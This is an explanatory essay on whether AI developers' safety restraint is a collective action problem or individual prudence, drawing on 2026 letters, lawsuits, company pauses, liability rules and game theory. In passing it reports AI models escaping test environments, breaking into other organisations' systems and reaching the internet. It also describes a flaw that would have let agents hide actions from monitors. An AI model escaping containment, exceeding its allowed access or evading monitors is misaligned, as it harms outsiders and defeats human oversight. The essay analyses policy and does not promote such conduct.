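# AI safety restraint: collective action in the public interest or individual prudence?

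## What does it mean to frame AI restraint as collective action or as prudence?

AI safety restraint means choosing, at some sacrifice, to develop or release AI more slowly, or with stronger safeguards, than competition alone would produce. For instance, a company might hold back a finished model for three more months of security testing, or pause a training run (the long computation that produces a model) until its engineers understand a fault. Those who want more restraint describe it in two ways. In the collective framing, adequate restraint is a shared good, and companies will supply too little of it unless they act together or a government requires it. In the prudence framing, each company should restrain itself out of self-interest or duty, whatever the others do.

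Both views appeared prominently in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies presented acting alone as the difficulty, writing in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They see acting together as the offence, and Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their objection to the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

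### The open letter

The employees say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", which nobody yet has the technical or governance tools to provide. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that followed a week later, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

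The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of people who signed the letter on its first day, 28 July. By 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it, 1,324 people had signed, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces Andrew Trask's count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 per cent of staff if LinkedIn's employee numbers are roughly right. SpaceX's AI company was conspicuously absent.

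OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company also helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The letter is therefore partly employees' testimony about the pressure they work under and partly the position of companies with a stake in the rules. Some critics suspect the signatories of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that established firms shape to their own advantage. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, answers that every signatory he knows is sincere. He may well be right, but even a sincere belief that nobody can easily slow down alone is convenient for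 a company that does not want to slow down.

### Shared benefits and private costs

The case for treating restraint as a collective matter begins with externalities, the harms or benefits of an action for people who are not party to it. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, AI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face bore some of the harm from a test it had not chosen to run.

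Restraint has external benefits, and some of these are public goods, meaning that nobody can exclude anyone from them and one person's enjoyment does not use them up. If a developer's extra testing makes an AI-driven attack on the banks less likely, its rivals' customers are safer too, and so are people who have never used AI. This reduction in risk fits the definition better than AI itself does, since a company can shut out anyone who does not pay for a subscription. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, uses the term too loosely when he calls AI itself a public good.

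Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Juvshik's everyday example is a subway that a whole city wants but each resident would rather not pay for. In AI, the free rider is a developer that keeps training while its rivals pause, and later shares in the public trust that their caution earned. If every developer reasons this way, they face a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leads to a result they all like less than one they could reach together. All the developers might prefer that everyone spend six more months on safety tests, but each might still rush because a slower developer would lose its customers.

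The possible responses differ in who makes the rules and who can enforce them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make, such as a pledge to publish safety results with every new model. Industry self-regulation consists of rules that an industry writes, and sometimes enforces, for its own members. For example, developers might agree on a common test for hacking ability and expel a member that skips it. Regulation comes from a public authority that can impose penalties, such as an agency that could fine any developer for training a powerful model without an outside audit.

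### Prudence as interest and as duty

A company might restrain itself regardless of what its rivals do, because restraint is in its own interest. A careful company avoids some of the lawsuits and lost contracts that follow when a model leaks customers' data or attacks another firm. The blogger thezvi thinks that all the labs invest far too little in safety work and that moving resources into it would be "selfishly good for the individual labs". If he is right, part of the missing restraint is a business mistake that a company can correct without anybody else's agreement.

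A company might also owe restraint to the people it endangers, even if it loses money. Four nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), and their complaint relies on a similar idea. In the passages included in HeadTopics' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, the plaintiffs argue that the law allows no other industry to treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable. They ask the court to stop the five companies from developing and releasing new models. Their argument applies whether or not safety is profitable and however fast competitors move.

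Prudence and duty to the public lead to different decisions once restraint becomes expensive. A company acting out of self-interest has reason to test for another month only if doing so saves it more than it costs. If the company also has a duty to the public, it may have to test anyway, because the losses that testing prevents for everyone else count too. A company that presents its caution as good business gives the public no reason to expect caution when it stops being profitable.

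### Agreement among companies and action by the public

The collective framing also covers two proposals. In one, companies agree among themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that he would like the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. In the other, the public acts through government, by passing a law or negotiating a treaty.

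The subscribers who sued in September rely on this distinction. They object only to the private agreement. Huamani reported that they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even an exemption from antitrust law.

An invented example shows why it matters who takes part in the decision. Suppose there are five AI companies, and delaying costs a company 10 units. Each delay lowers each company's expected losses by 4 units and those of everyone else by 30 in total. A company that delays alone loses 10 and gains 4, so it does not delay. If all five delay, each loses 10 and gains 20. The companies therefore have a collective action problem, which an enforceable agreement would solve.

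Now suppose that most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so that each delay saves each company only 1 unit. If all five delay, each loses 10 units and saves 5. The companies would all prefer to carry on, even though each delay would save outsiders 30 units and lose the delaying company only 10. Only the outsiders have a reason to change the result, through a government or a court. Public discussion tends to treat the two cases as one. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* includes a comment on the letter by Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest in accelerating as hard as they can, even if humanity would do better if the technology arrived more slowly. That is true in both cases, but an agreement among companies helps only in the first.

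An agreement can also serve the industry at the public's expense. Suppose the five developers each promise to release one new model a year instead of three, but leave subscription prices unchanged, keep what they save on computing and do no additional safety testing. Development slows and every developer gains, while subscribers get less for their money and nobody is safer. The September plaintiffs allege this kind of loss to subscribers, and CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their view that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

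Chinese state media raised a different objection to the slowdown that Amodei proposed in an essay that month. China Daily called it a "club" whose founders had drafted the membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Beijing has its own reasons to dislike the plan, since Amodei wrote of widening the American lead over China. But the same suspicion is fair for any pact among competitors, and slower releases don't dispel it. Terms that require members to do costly safety work and let outsiders check that work would be better evidence.

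### Incentives, remedies and blame

Someone who uses either framing may be describing the companies' incentives, recommending a remedy or saying who is responsible. These are separate claims, but people often slide from one to another.

Juvshik argues that AI research has a free-rider problem, and that regulation is often the only alternative when trust and goodwill cannot overcome such a problem. Juvshik concludes that governments should regulate AI, with fines or shutdowns for those who disobey. The argument is reasonable, but it needs the premise that trust and goodwill are too weak among a handful of AI companies, and the description of incentives does not establish that. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, found three main types of solution in the research on collective action: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by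 the community concerned. They concluded that no single type is likely to deal with every problem AI raises. They also distinguished problems in which individual and collective interests diverge from problems in which those interests converge, such as choosing a common technical platform. Problems of the second kind are generally easier to solve.

The signatories of the July letter signed the same description of incentives but disagree about what to do. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. Schulman takes a third position, hoping for a voluntary start.

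Believing that restraint is prudent doesn't determine the remedy either. The blogger who thinks safety work would benefit each lab also wants the law to make a lab pause its frontier training if it cannot pass required safety tests. These views are consistent, since governments also require drivers to wear seat belts that protect the drivers themselves. The November plaintiffs place a duty on each company separately and ask a public authority to enforce it on all five.

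Drawing conclusions about responsibility from incentives needs more care, because an explanation can be mistaken for an excuse. The letter's signatories wrote of *pressure* not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in his own comment, writing that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios summarized the signatories as acknowledging that no individual lab can *afford* to. Pressure, unwillingness and inability differ, and only inability comes close to excusing anyone. A company under pressure still makes a choice, so its critics can accept the letter's whole account of competition and still blame the company.

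Accusing an AI company of free riding makes sense only if other companies are holding back. Juvshik explains that philosophers tend to regard free riding as unethical because the free rider fails to reciprocate when others contribute their fair share. If no company holds back, a company that races has no restraint to reciprocate. Its critics then have to appeal to a duty not to endanger people, which applies whether or not rivals observe it.

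### What each framing needs in order to be right

Self-interest is enough only if the level of restraint that public safety requires saves a company more than it costs, even while its rivals carry on at full speed. Some caution is plausibly profitable, but it is much less obvious that a company would profit from as much as public safety requires.

The appeal to duty is strongest where one company's restraint changes the outcome. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model in the same month, a delay may protect nobody, and the company's only remaining duty is to avoid taking part in the harm itself. To work as a policy, the appeal also depends on companies keeping their promises when doing so hurts their business.

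An agreement among companies has to meet more conditions. Members have to gain more from joint restraint than they lose, as in the first version of the five-company example. They have to be able to detect cheating, and the law has to permit the arrangement. The companies that matter also have to join. SpaceX's AI company was missing from the July letter, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals in September. Getting Chinese developers to join would be harder.

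Public action requires a government that is able and willing to measure the capabilities whose development it wants to pace, and to punish those who break the rules. That willingness was in doubt in September 2026, when President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would grant the companies an antitrust exemption. Juvshik also points out that American law would leave developers in other countries free to continue.

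Which of these sets of conditions holds can depend on the amount of restraint. For a given company, a first month of extra testing might be profitable, a second worthwhile only if its rivals match it, and a third worthwhile only to people outside the industry.

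## How much restraint is in a single company's own interest?

A company profits from caution only to the extent that the harm it prevents would have hurt the company itself. That happens when customers leave, victims sue, insurers raise their prices, thieves copy a badly guarded model, employees resign or legislators write stricter rules. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, argued that AI companies have the same incentives to be careful as companies in other industries, but in a weaker form. The incidents and pauses of 2026 can help test that claim.

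### Customers, employees and the company's own property

Customers will pay for safety if they can recognise it, and in AI they mostly can't. A buyer can compare two models' prices and speed in an afternoon, but can't tell which is more likely to break into somebody's network. The developer may not know either, because even experts struggle to interpret the neural networks inside these models. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Subscribers couldn't have discovered this by using ChatGPT, so they couldn't have switched to a rival because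 of it.

Customers can also wait to see which products fail. This works for small, frequent faults, such as a coding assistant that deletes files, but it gives no warning of a disaster that has never happened before.

The victims of an AI incident may not be the company's customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the July incident affected Hugging Face and four unnamed services, none of which had to be an OpenAI customer to be harmed. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the safeguards then protecting its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had suitable safeguards and used them where it had paying customers. Outsiders got less protection than customers, as one would expect if revenue were the main reason for caution. There may be an innocent explanation, since developers often switch safeguards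 off to measure a model's full capabilities.

Employees know more than customers do, and a company that depends on scarce researchers has to care what they think. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is an employer's account of why people accepted his offers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that some candidates praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters.

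Staff pressure for restraint also tends to weaken, because employees who own shares gain from fast growth and those who object most strongly may leave. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies and accused them of gambling with people's lives when he resigned from Anthropic. A departure like his may embarrass the company, but it also removes someone who would have argued for caution internally.

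A company's most direct reason for caution is to protect its own property. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, and that it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The company would mainly lose business from a theft, but a thief might use the model to attack hospitals. If the company guards its weights only for their commercial value, it will protect them less than the danger to everyone else justifies.

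Caution may also help a company avoid stricter laws. A serious accident would probably bring new rules for the whole industry, so a company that prevents one pays for the precautions itself but shares the benefit with its rivals. Its effort is wasted if a careless rival has the accident instead. Companies also have less reason to fear regulation when the government shows little wish to regulate, as President Trump did in September 2026.

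### A delay that costs $1bn

Even if every victim could sue successfully, a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that a company with $50bn to lose could spend $1bn on a delay that cuts the chance of a $500bn accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The delay would reduce the expected harm to the public from $5bn to $2.5bn, but the company's own expected loss would fall only from $0.5bn to $0.25bn. The company would be spending $1bn to save $0.25bn, so it would not delay.

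The company's gain is the fall in the probability of the accident, multiplied by either the cost of the accident or the most the company can lose, whichever is smaller:

company's gain = (fall in probability) × min(cost of accident, most the company can lose)

Changing the numbers shows where self-interest is enough.

| Cost of accident | Most the company can lose | Chance of accident | Public's gain from delay | Company's gain from delay | Does the company spend $1bn to delay? |
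|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $50bn | 1% to 0.5% | $2.5bn | $0.25bn | No |
| $500bn | $300bn | 1% to 0.5% | $2.5bn | $1.5bn | Yes |
| $100bn | $50bn | 1% to 0.5% | $0.5bn | $0.25bn | No, and the delay would cost more than it saves the public |
| $20bn | $50bn | 20% to 10% | $2bn | $2bn | Yes |

With the original probabilities, the company delays only if it has more than $200bn to lose. A poorer company still chooses well when it could pay for the possible accident in full, as in the last row. It will also take cheap precautions against a very large accident. The company with $50bn to lose would spend up to $250m on the delay in the original example. Precautions that cost between $250m and $2.5bn would benefit the public on balance, but the company has no financial reason to take them.

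A ceiling of $50bn is probably too low for the largest developers. Anthropic raised $81bn by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and the whole company is worth more than the shares it sold. Its owners therefore have a lot to lose, which makes the prudence framing more plausible for a company of this size than for a small start-up. But even with a higher ceiling, a company's incentive to reduce risk can be much smaller than the public benefit. If an accident would cost $5tn, halving the same 1 per cent risk is worth $25bn to the public, while a company with $300bn to lose would still spend no more than $1.5bn on it.

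A company's wealth also matters less if victims often fail to win compensation. Suppose the company can pay the full $500bn, but victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time. Delaying would then save the company just $0.6bn or so, so it goes ahead.

If $0.8bn of the $1bn cost is profit on sales that pass to a rival, the rival gains what the company loses, so the cost to society is nearer $0.2bn. That makes the delay better for the public than it first appeared. But users also have to wait for the new model. If it would have helped hospitals find treatments or security teams repair their software, the public loses those benefits in the meantime, and they could be worth more than the harm avoided. The delay may also prevent less harm if customers switch to a rival's model that is just as likely to cause an accident. Nobody can currently measure the chance of a catastrophic AI accident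 to within half a percentage point, so a real company would have to guess the most important number in this decision.

### Negligence and reasonable care

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The injured person has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. The American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, someone is negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In the example above, the delay costs $1bn and prevents $2.5bn of expected harm, so a company that refused to delay would be negligent.

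Under a negligence rule, a company that delays has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Delaying therefore removes its whole expected liability of $0.5bn instead of half of it. That is still less than the $1bn cost of delay, but the company would now delay if it could lose more than $100bn, down from $200bn. The improvement depends on a court being able to work out, after the accident, that the company should have delayed.

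Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. When a precaution becomes common in an industry and experts generally approve of it, it can become evidence of what reasonable care requires, even if some companies have not adopted it.

Precautions that a few companies choose for themselves, such as OpenAI's new monitoring rules, could create a legal risk for companies that don't take them, even without an agreement or a new law. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated systems that watch for behaviour such as data theft or unauthorised access and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting it. If the systems identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected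 to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If most developers adopted similar rules, someone harmed by an unmonitored model could cite those rules in court.

Common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tug companies did not supply them. An AI company therefore can't safely assume that a precaution is unnecessary just because its rivals also neglect it. A company may also hesitate to start an expensive practice if a court could later blame it for stopping.

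Wildeford cites work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argue that existing law can apply to a company whose AI creates a destructive computer worm, pursues its goals in harmful ways or lacks reasonable safeguards against criminals. But victims of AI agents may struggle to identify whom to sue. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research organisation Transluce found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists three companies that Google's Gemini broke into in May. Google disclosed this in September, after a newspaper asked about it. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If victims depend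 on the developer to learn who harmed them, a developer that discloses less may pay less in damages.

Amodei wants to keep fault as the test for liability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. He also thinks liability cannot ensure safety without regulation. thezvi agrees and considers liability a vital tool, but says its incentives "do not line up" with public safety. Amodei's preference for a fault test deserves some scepticism because he heads an AI company, which under that test would owe nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

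### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims still have to prove who caused the harm, but they don't have to find out what happened inside the company and persuade a court that somebody should have acted differently. The company also has a reason to take precautions that no judge would think to ask about, and to consider whether a risky experiment is worth running.

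Strict liability does not remove the limit on how much a company can lose. In the worked example, it does not change the decision of a company with $50bn to lose, because delaying reduces its expected payments by only $0.25bn. A negligence rule gives the company a somewhat stronger reason to delay, since it escapes liability altogether by doing so. Strict liability is more useful when the court would not know which precaution to demand. It also gives victims of an unavoidable accident some compensation, which they would not get under a negligence rule.

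Insurance spreads losses and can reward caution, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its client's safety work and charge a careless client more. But insurers normally set prices from a history of claims, and none exists for catastrophic AI accidents. A company that can lose at most $50bn also has no financial reason to buy $500bn of cover, because most of the premium would cover other people's losses that the company would never have to pay.

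A government can address this second problem by making insurance compulsory, as governments commonly do for drivers. Suppose a company must hold $300bn of cover before it releases a model, and the premium equals the expected claims. The premium is then $3bn (1 per cent of $300bn) without the delay and $1.5bn with it. The delay costs the company $1bn but saves it $1.5bn in premiums, so it delays, even though it has only $50bn of its own to lose. This works only if the insurer can tell how much the delay reduces the risk, so the insurer faces the same difficulty in judging safety that customers did.

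Somebody also has to be able to pay the $300bn. Insurers rely on most clients not having accidents in the same year, but one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Askell and colleagues noted that the damage might be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. Many countries face a similar problem with nuclear power. They make plant operators strictly liable and require them to insure, but cap what they must pay. The state or the victims bear any loss above the cap. A similar scheme for AI might make developers much more careful about accidents costing tens of billions of dollars, but give them little extra reason to prevent one costing trillions.

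The worst possible accidents would leave nobody to compensate. Wildeford recalls the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. If a dam could kill everyone on Earth, he observes, nobody would be left to improve the rules afterwards. Nobody would be left to sue the owner either, so liability can discourage such an accident only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents with similar causes.

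### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later allowed some of this work to resume under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

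The company gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking. It described the cost only in general terms, as "great cost and delays to frontier research", but estimated that the new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it watches.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's revenue rose to $6.7bn in the second quarter, but its operating loss grew from $9.3bn to $12.3bn, and some investors were disappointed that it had not caught up with Anthropic. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during the two-week pause, so it did not forgo the roughly $1bn in revenue it takes in over that time. Its losses from the pause came from engineering work, disrupted research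 and delayed releases. Altman said that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect releases further ahead.

The article also reports that online commenters suspected developers might cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell a real safety concern from an excuse, just as they find it hard to judge whether a model is safe.

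OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence of caution before harm. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. Internal test results prompted the decision, and Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, required it to slow down. A company can change such rules, as Anthropic did in February when it withdrew a promise to pause training, but OpenAI followed its own. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks before announcing on 1 September that the model would be available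 soon.

Another pause began in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. They found several unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's developers released updates after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Everyone who installs the updates is a little safer, but OpenAI cannot charge them for it, so a company counting only its own gains would undervalue this sort of work.

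During the same pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI spoke of balancing the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The company gave up expected sales, in an amount only it could estimate, before any customer had used the model. Its researchers had information that customers lacked, which supports the idea that employees can be an effective source of restraint. But OpenAI was also dealing with two months of public embarrassment by then, and another escape would have badly damaged its reputation.

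### Anthropic's delay and the question of timing

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, looks at first like the clearest case of a company being prudent without an accident to prompt it. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He says no incident, or suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

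He calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving over 100 more. These people could otherwise have been making the models more capable. The sacrifice is reduced, however, because smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects it to make up for part of the lost time. METR had also recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company moving at that speed can delay for six weeks and still be well ahead of its previous schedule.

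Anthropic had accidents too, disclosing in July that Claude had broken into three organisations during testing. Amodei may be right that no incident caused the November delay, but the company decided on it after months in which it and its competitors had learned how their models could escape. The incidents affecting Hugging Face and others were part of the evidence that stricter security was worthwhile.

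This is a reasonable way for a company to learn if the early accidents are small. Daily Sabah reports that the break-ins of 2026 have had no significant consequences so far. OpenAI tightened its controls after the July attack, then slowed Astra because of test results, without waiting for Astra to attack anybody. Caution that begins with a minor accident can prevent a major one. But companies cannot count on a minor accident coming first, and some of the harm from the July attack fell on outsiders.

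The motives are harder to judge than the dates. Amodei says Anthropic's recent voluntary steps demonstrate the principles he wants Congress to put into law, so the delay may have been meant to influence legislators and rivals as well as to make the next model safer. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, which appeals to duty more than to profit. thezvi is less generous, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes does not.

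Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company went public. Other news may have caused the rise, and a single day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety work by January. An extension would be better evidence of the company's willingness to lose money, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

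## When does one company's restraint depend on what the others do?

One company might delay a model only if its rivals delayed theirs. Another might release its model, or delay it, whatever its rivals did. Game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps distinguish these cases.

### Three games

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Both rank the four possible results in the same way, each from its own side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

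| Game | Both restrain | Company restrains alone | Company races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Prudence case | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the company assigns to its rival restraining itself. The company then compares the expected payoffs of restraint and racing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these are:

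restraint = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Racing is better than restraint by 1, whatever the value of p. So both companies race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would help.

In the assurance game, the company likes joint restraint best but would hate to be the only one holding back:

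restraint = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is the better choice for a company if p, the probability that the other company restrains itself, is above one half. If both companies expect restraint, both restrain themselves, and if both expect a race, both race. In either case, neither wants to change its choice alone.

In the prudence case, restraint yields 3 + p and racing yields 1 + p, so restraint is always better by 2. The company's decision depends on its rival only in the assurance game.

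The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. If holding back alone would nearly ruin the company, making its payoff −2 instead of 1, p would have to exceed four fifths. Assurance is also harder with more rivals. Suppose a company has four rivals and needs all of them to hold back. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent, so the company races.

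The dispute between the two framings is partly about which of these games AI companies are playing. Someone who thinks it is the prisoner's dilemma will want penalties, while someone who thinks it is the assurance game may be satisfied with a way for companies to reassure each other. thezvi's claim that more safety work would be selfishly good for each lab describes the prudence case.

Companies' statements about themselves rarely show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's researchers want common safety rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. That concern fits both games, since restraint alone is the worst result in each. The games differ in whether OpenAI would hold back if its rivals did, and its call for common rules doesn't show which is true, because a company that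 secretly planned to race would also call for them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, raises a similar doubt about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will never slow down.

A company's behaviour is better evidence of which case it is in. Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks without requiring anyone to match it, which would be a mistake in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. For a delay of that length, Anthropic seems to have been either in the prudence case or in an assurance game with some confidence that its rivals would also show restraint. The postponement is only weak evidence about which case would apply to a delay of a year.

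The companies may also have different preferences. If a company with assurance preferences faces one with prisoner's dilemma preferences, it can predict that its rival will race, so it races too. Two companies that both prefer joint restraint can end up racing only because each suspects the other of having prisoner's dilemma preferences.

Repetition makes cooperation easier even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each will restrain itself until the other races, then race in every later round. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in each round after that, instead of 3 every time. If the chance of another round is always at least one half, it gains nothing by cheating. This works only if the companies can see each other cheat and there is a later round in which to retaliate. Askell and colleagues point out that very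 rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single game, because one company could gain a huge advantage before anybody responded.

### A race in which caution costs speed

A company can also choose how careful to be, rather than only whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a contest between teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

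Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

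Consider first a race in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

gain from a better chance of winning = (ε/μ) × s × e

loss from a more dangerous victory = ε × (1/n)

The gain is the extra chance of winning, ε/μ, multiplied by the value of winning instead of losing. The loss arises because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now win with a riskier AI. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, at

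s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. This happens although every team regards a disaster as the worst possible result.

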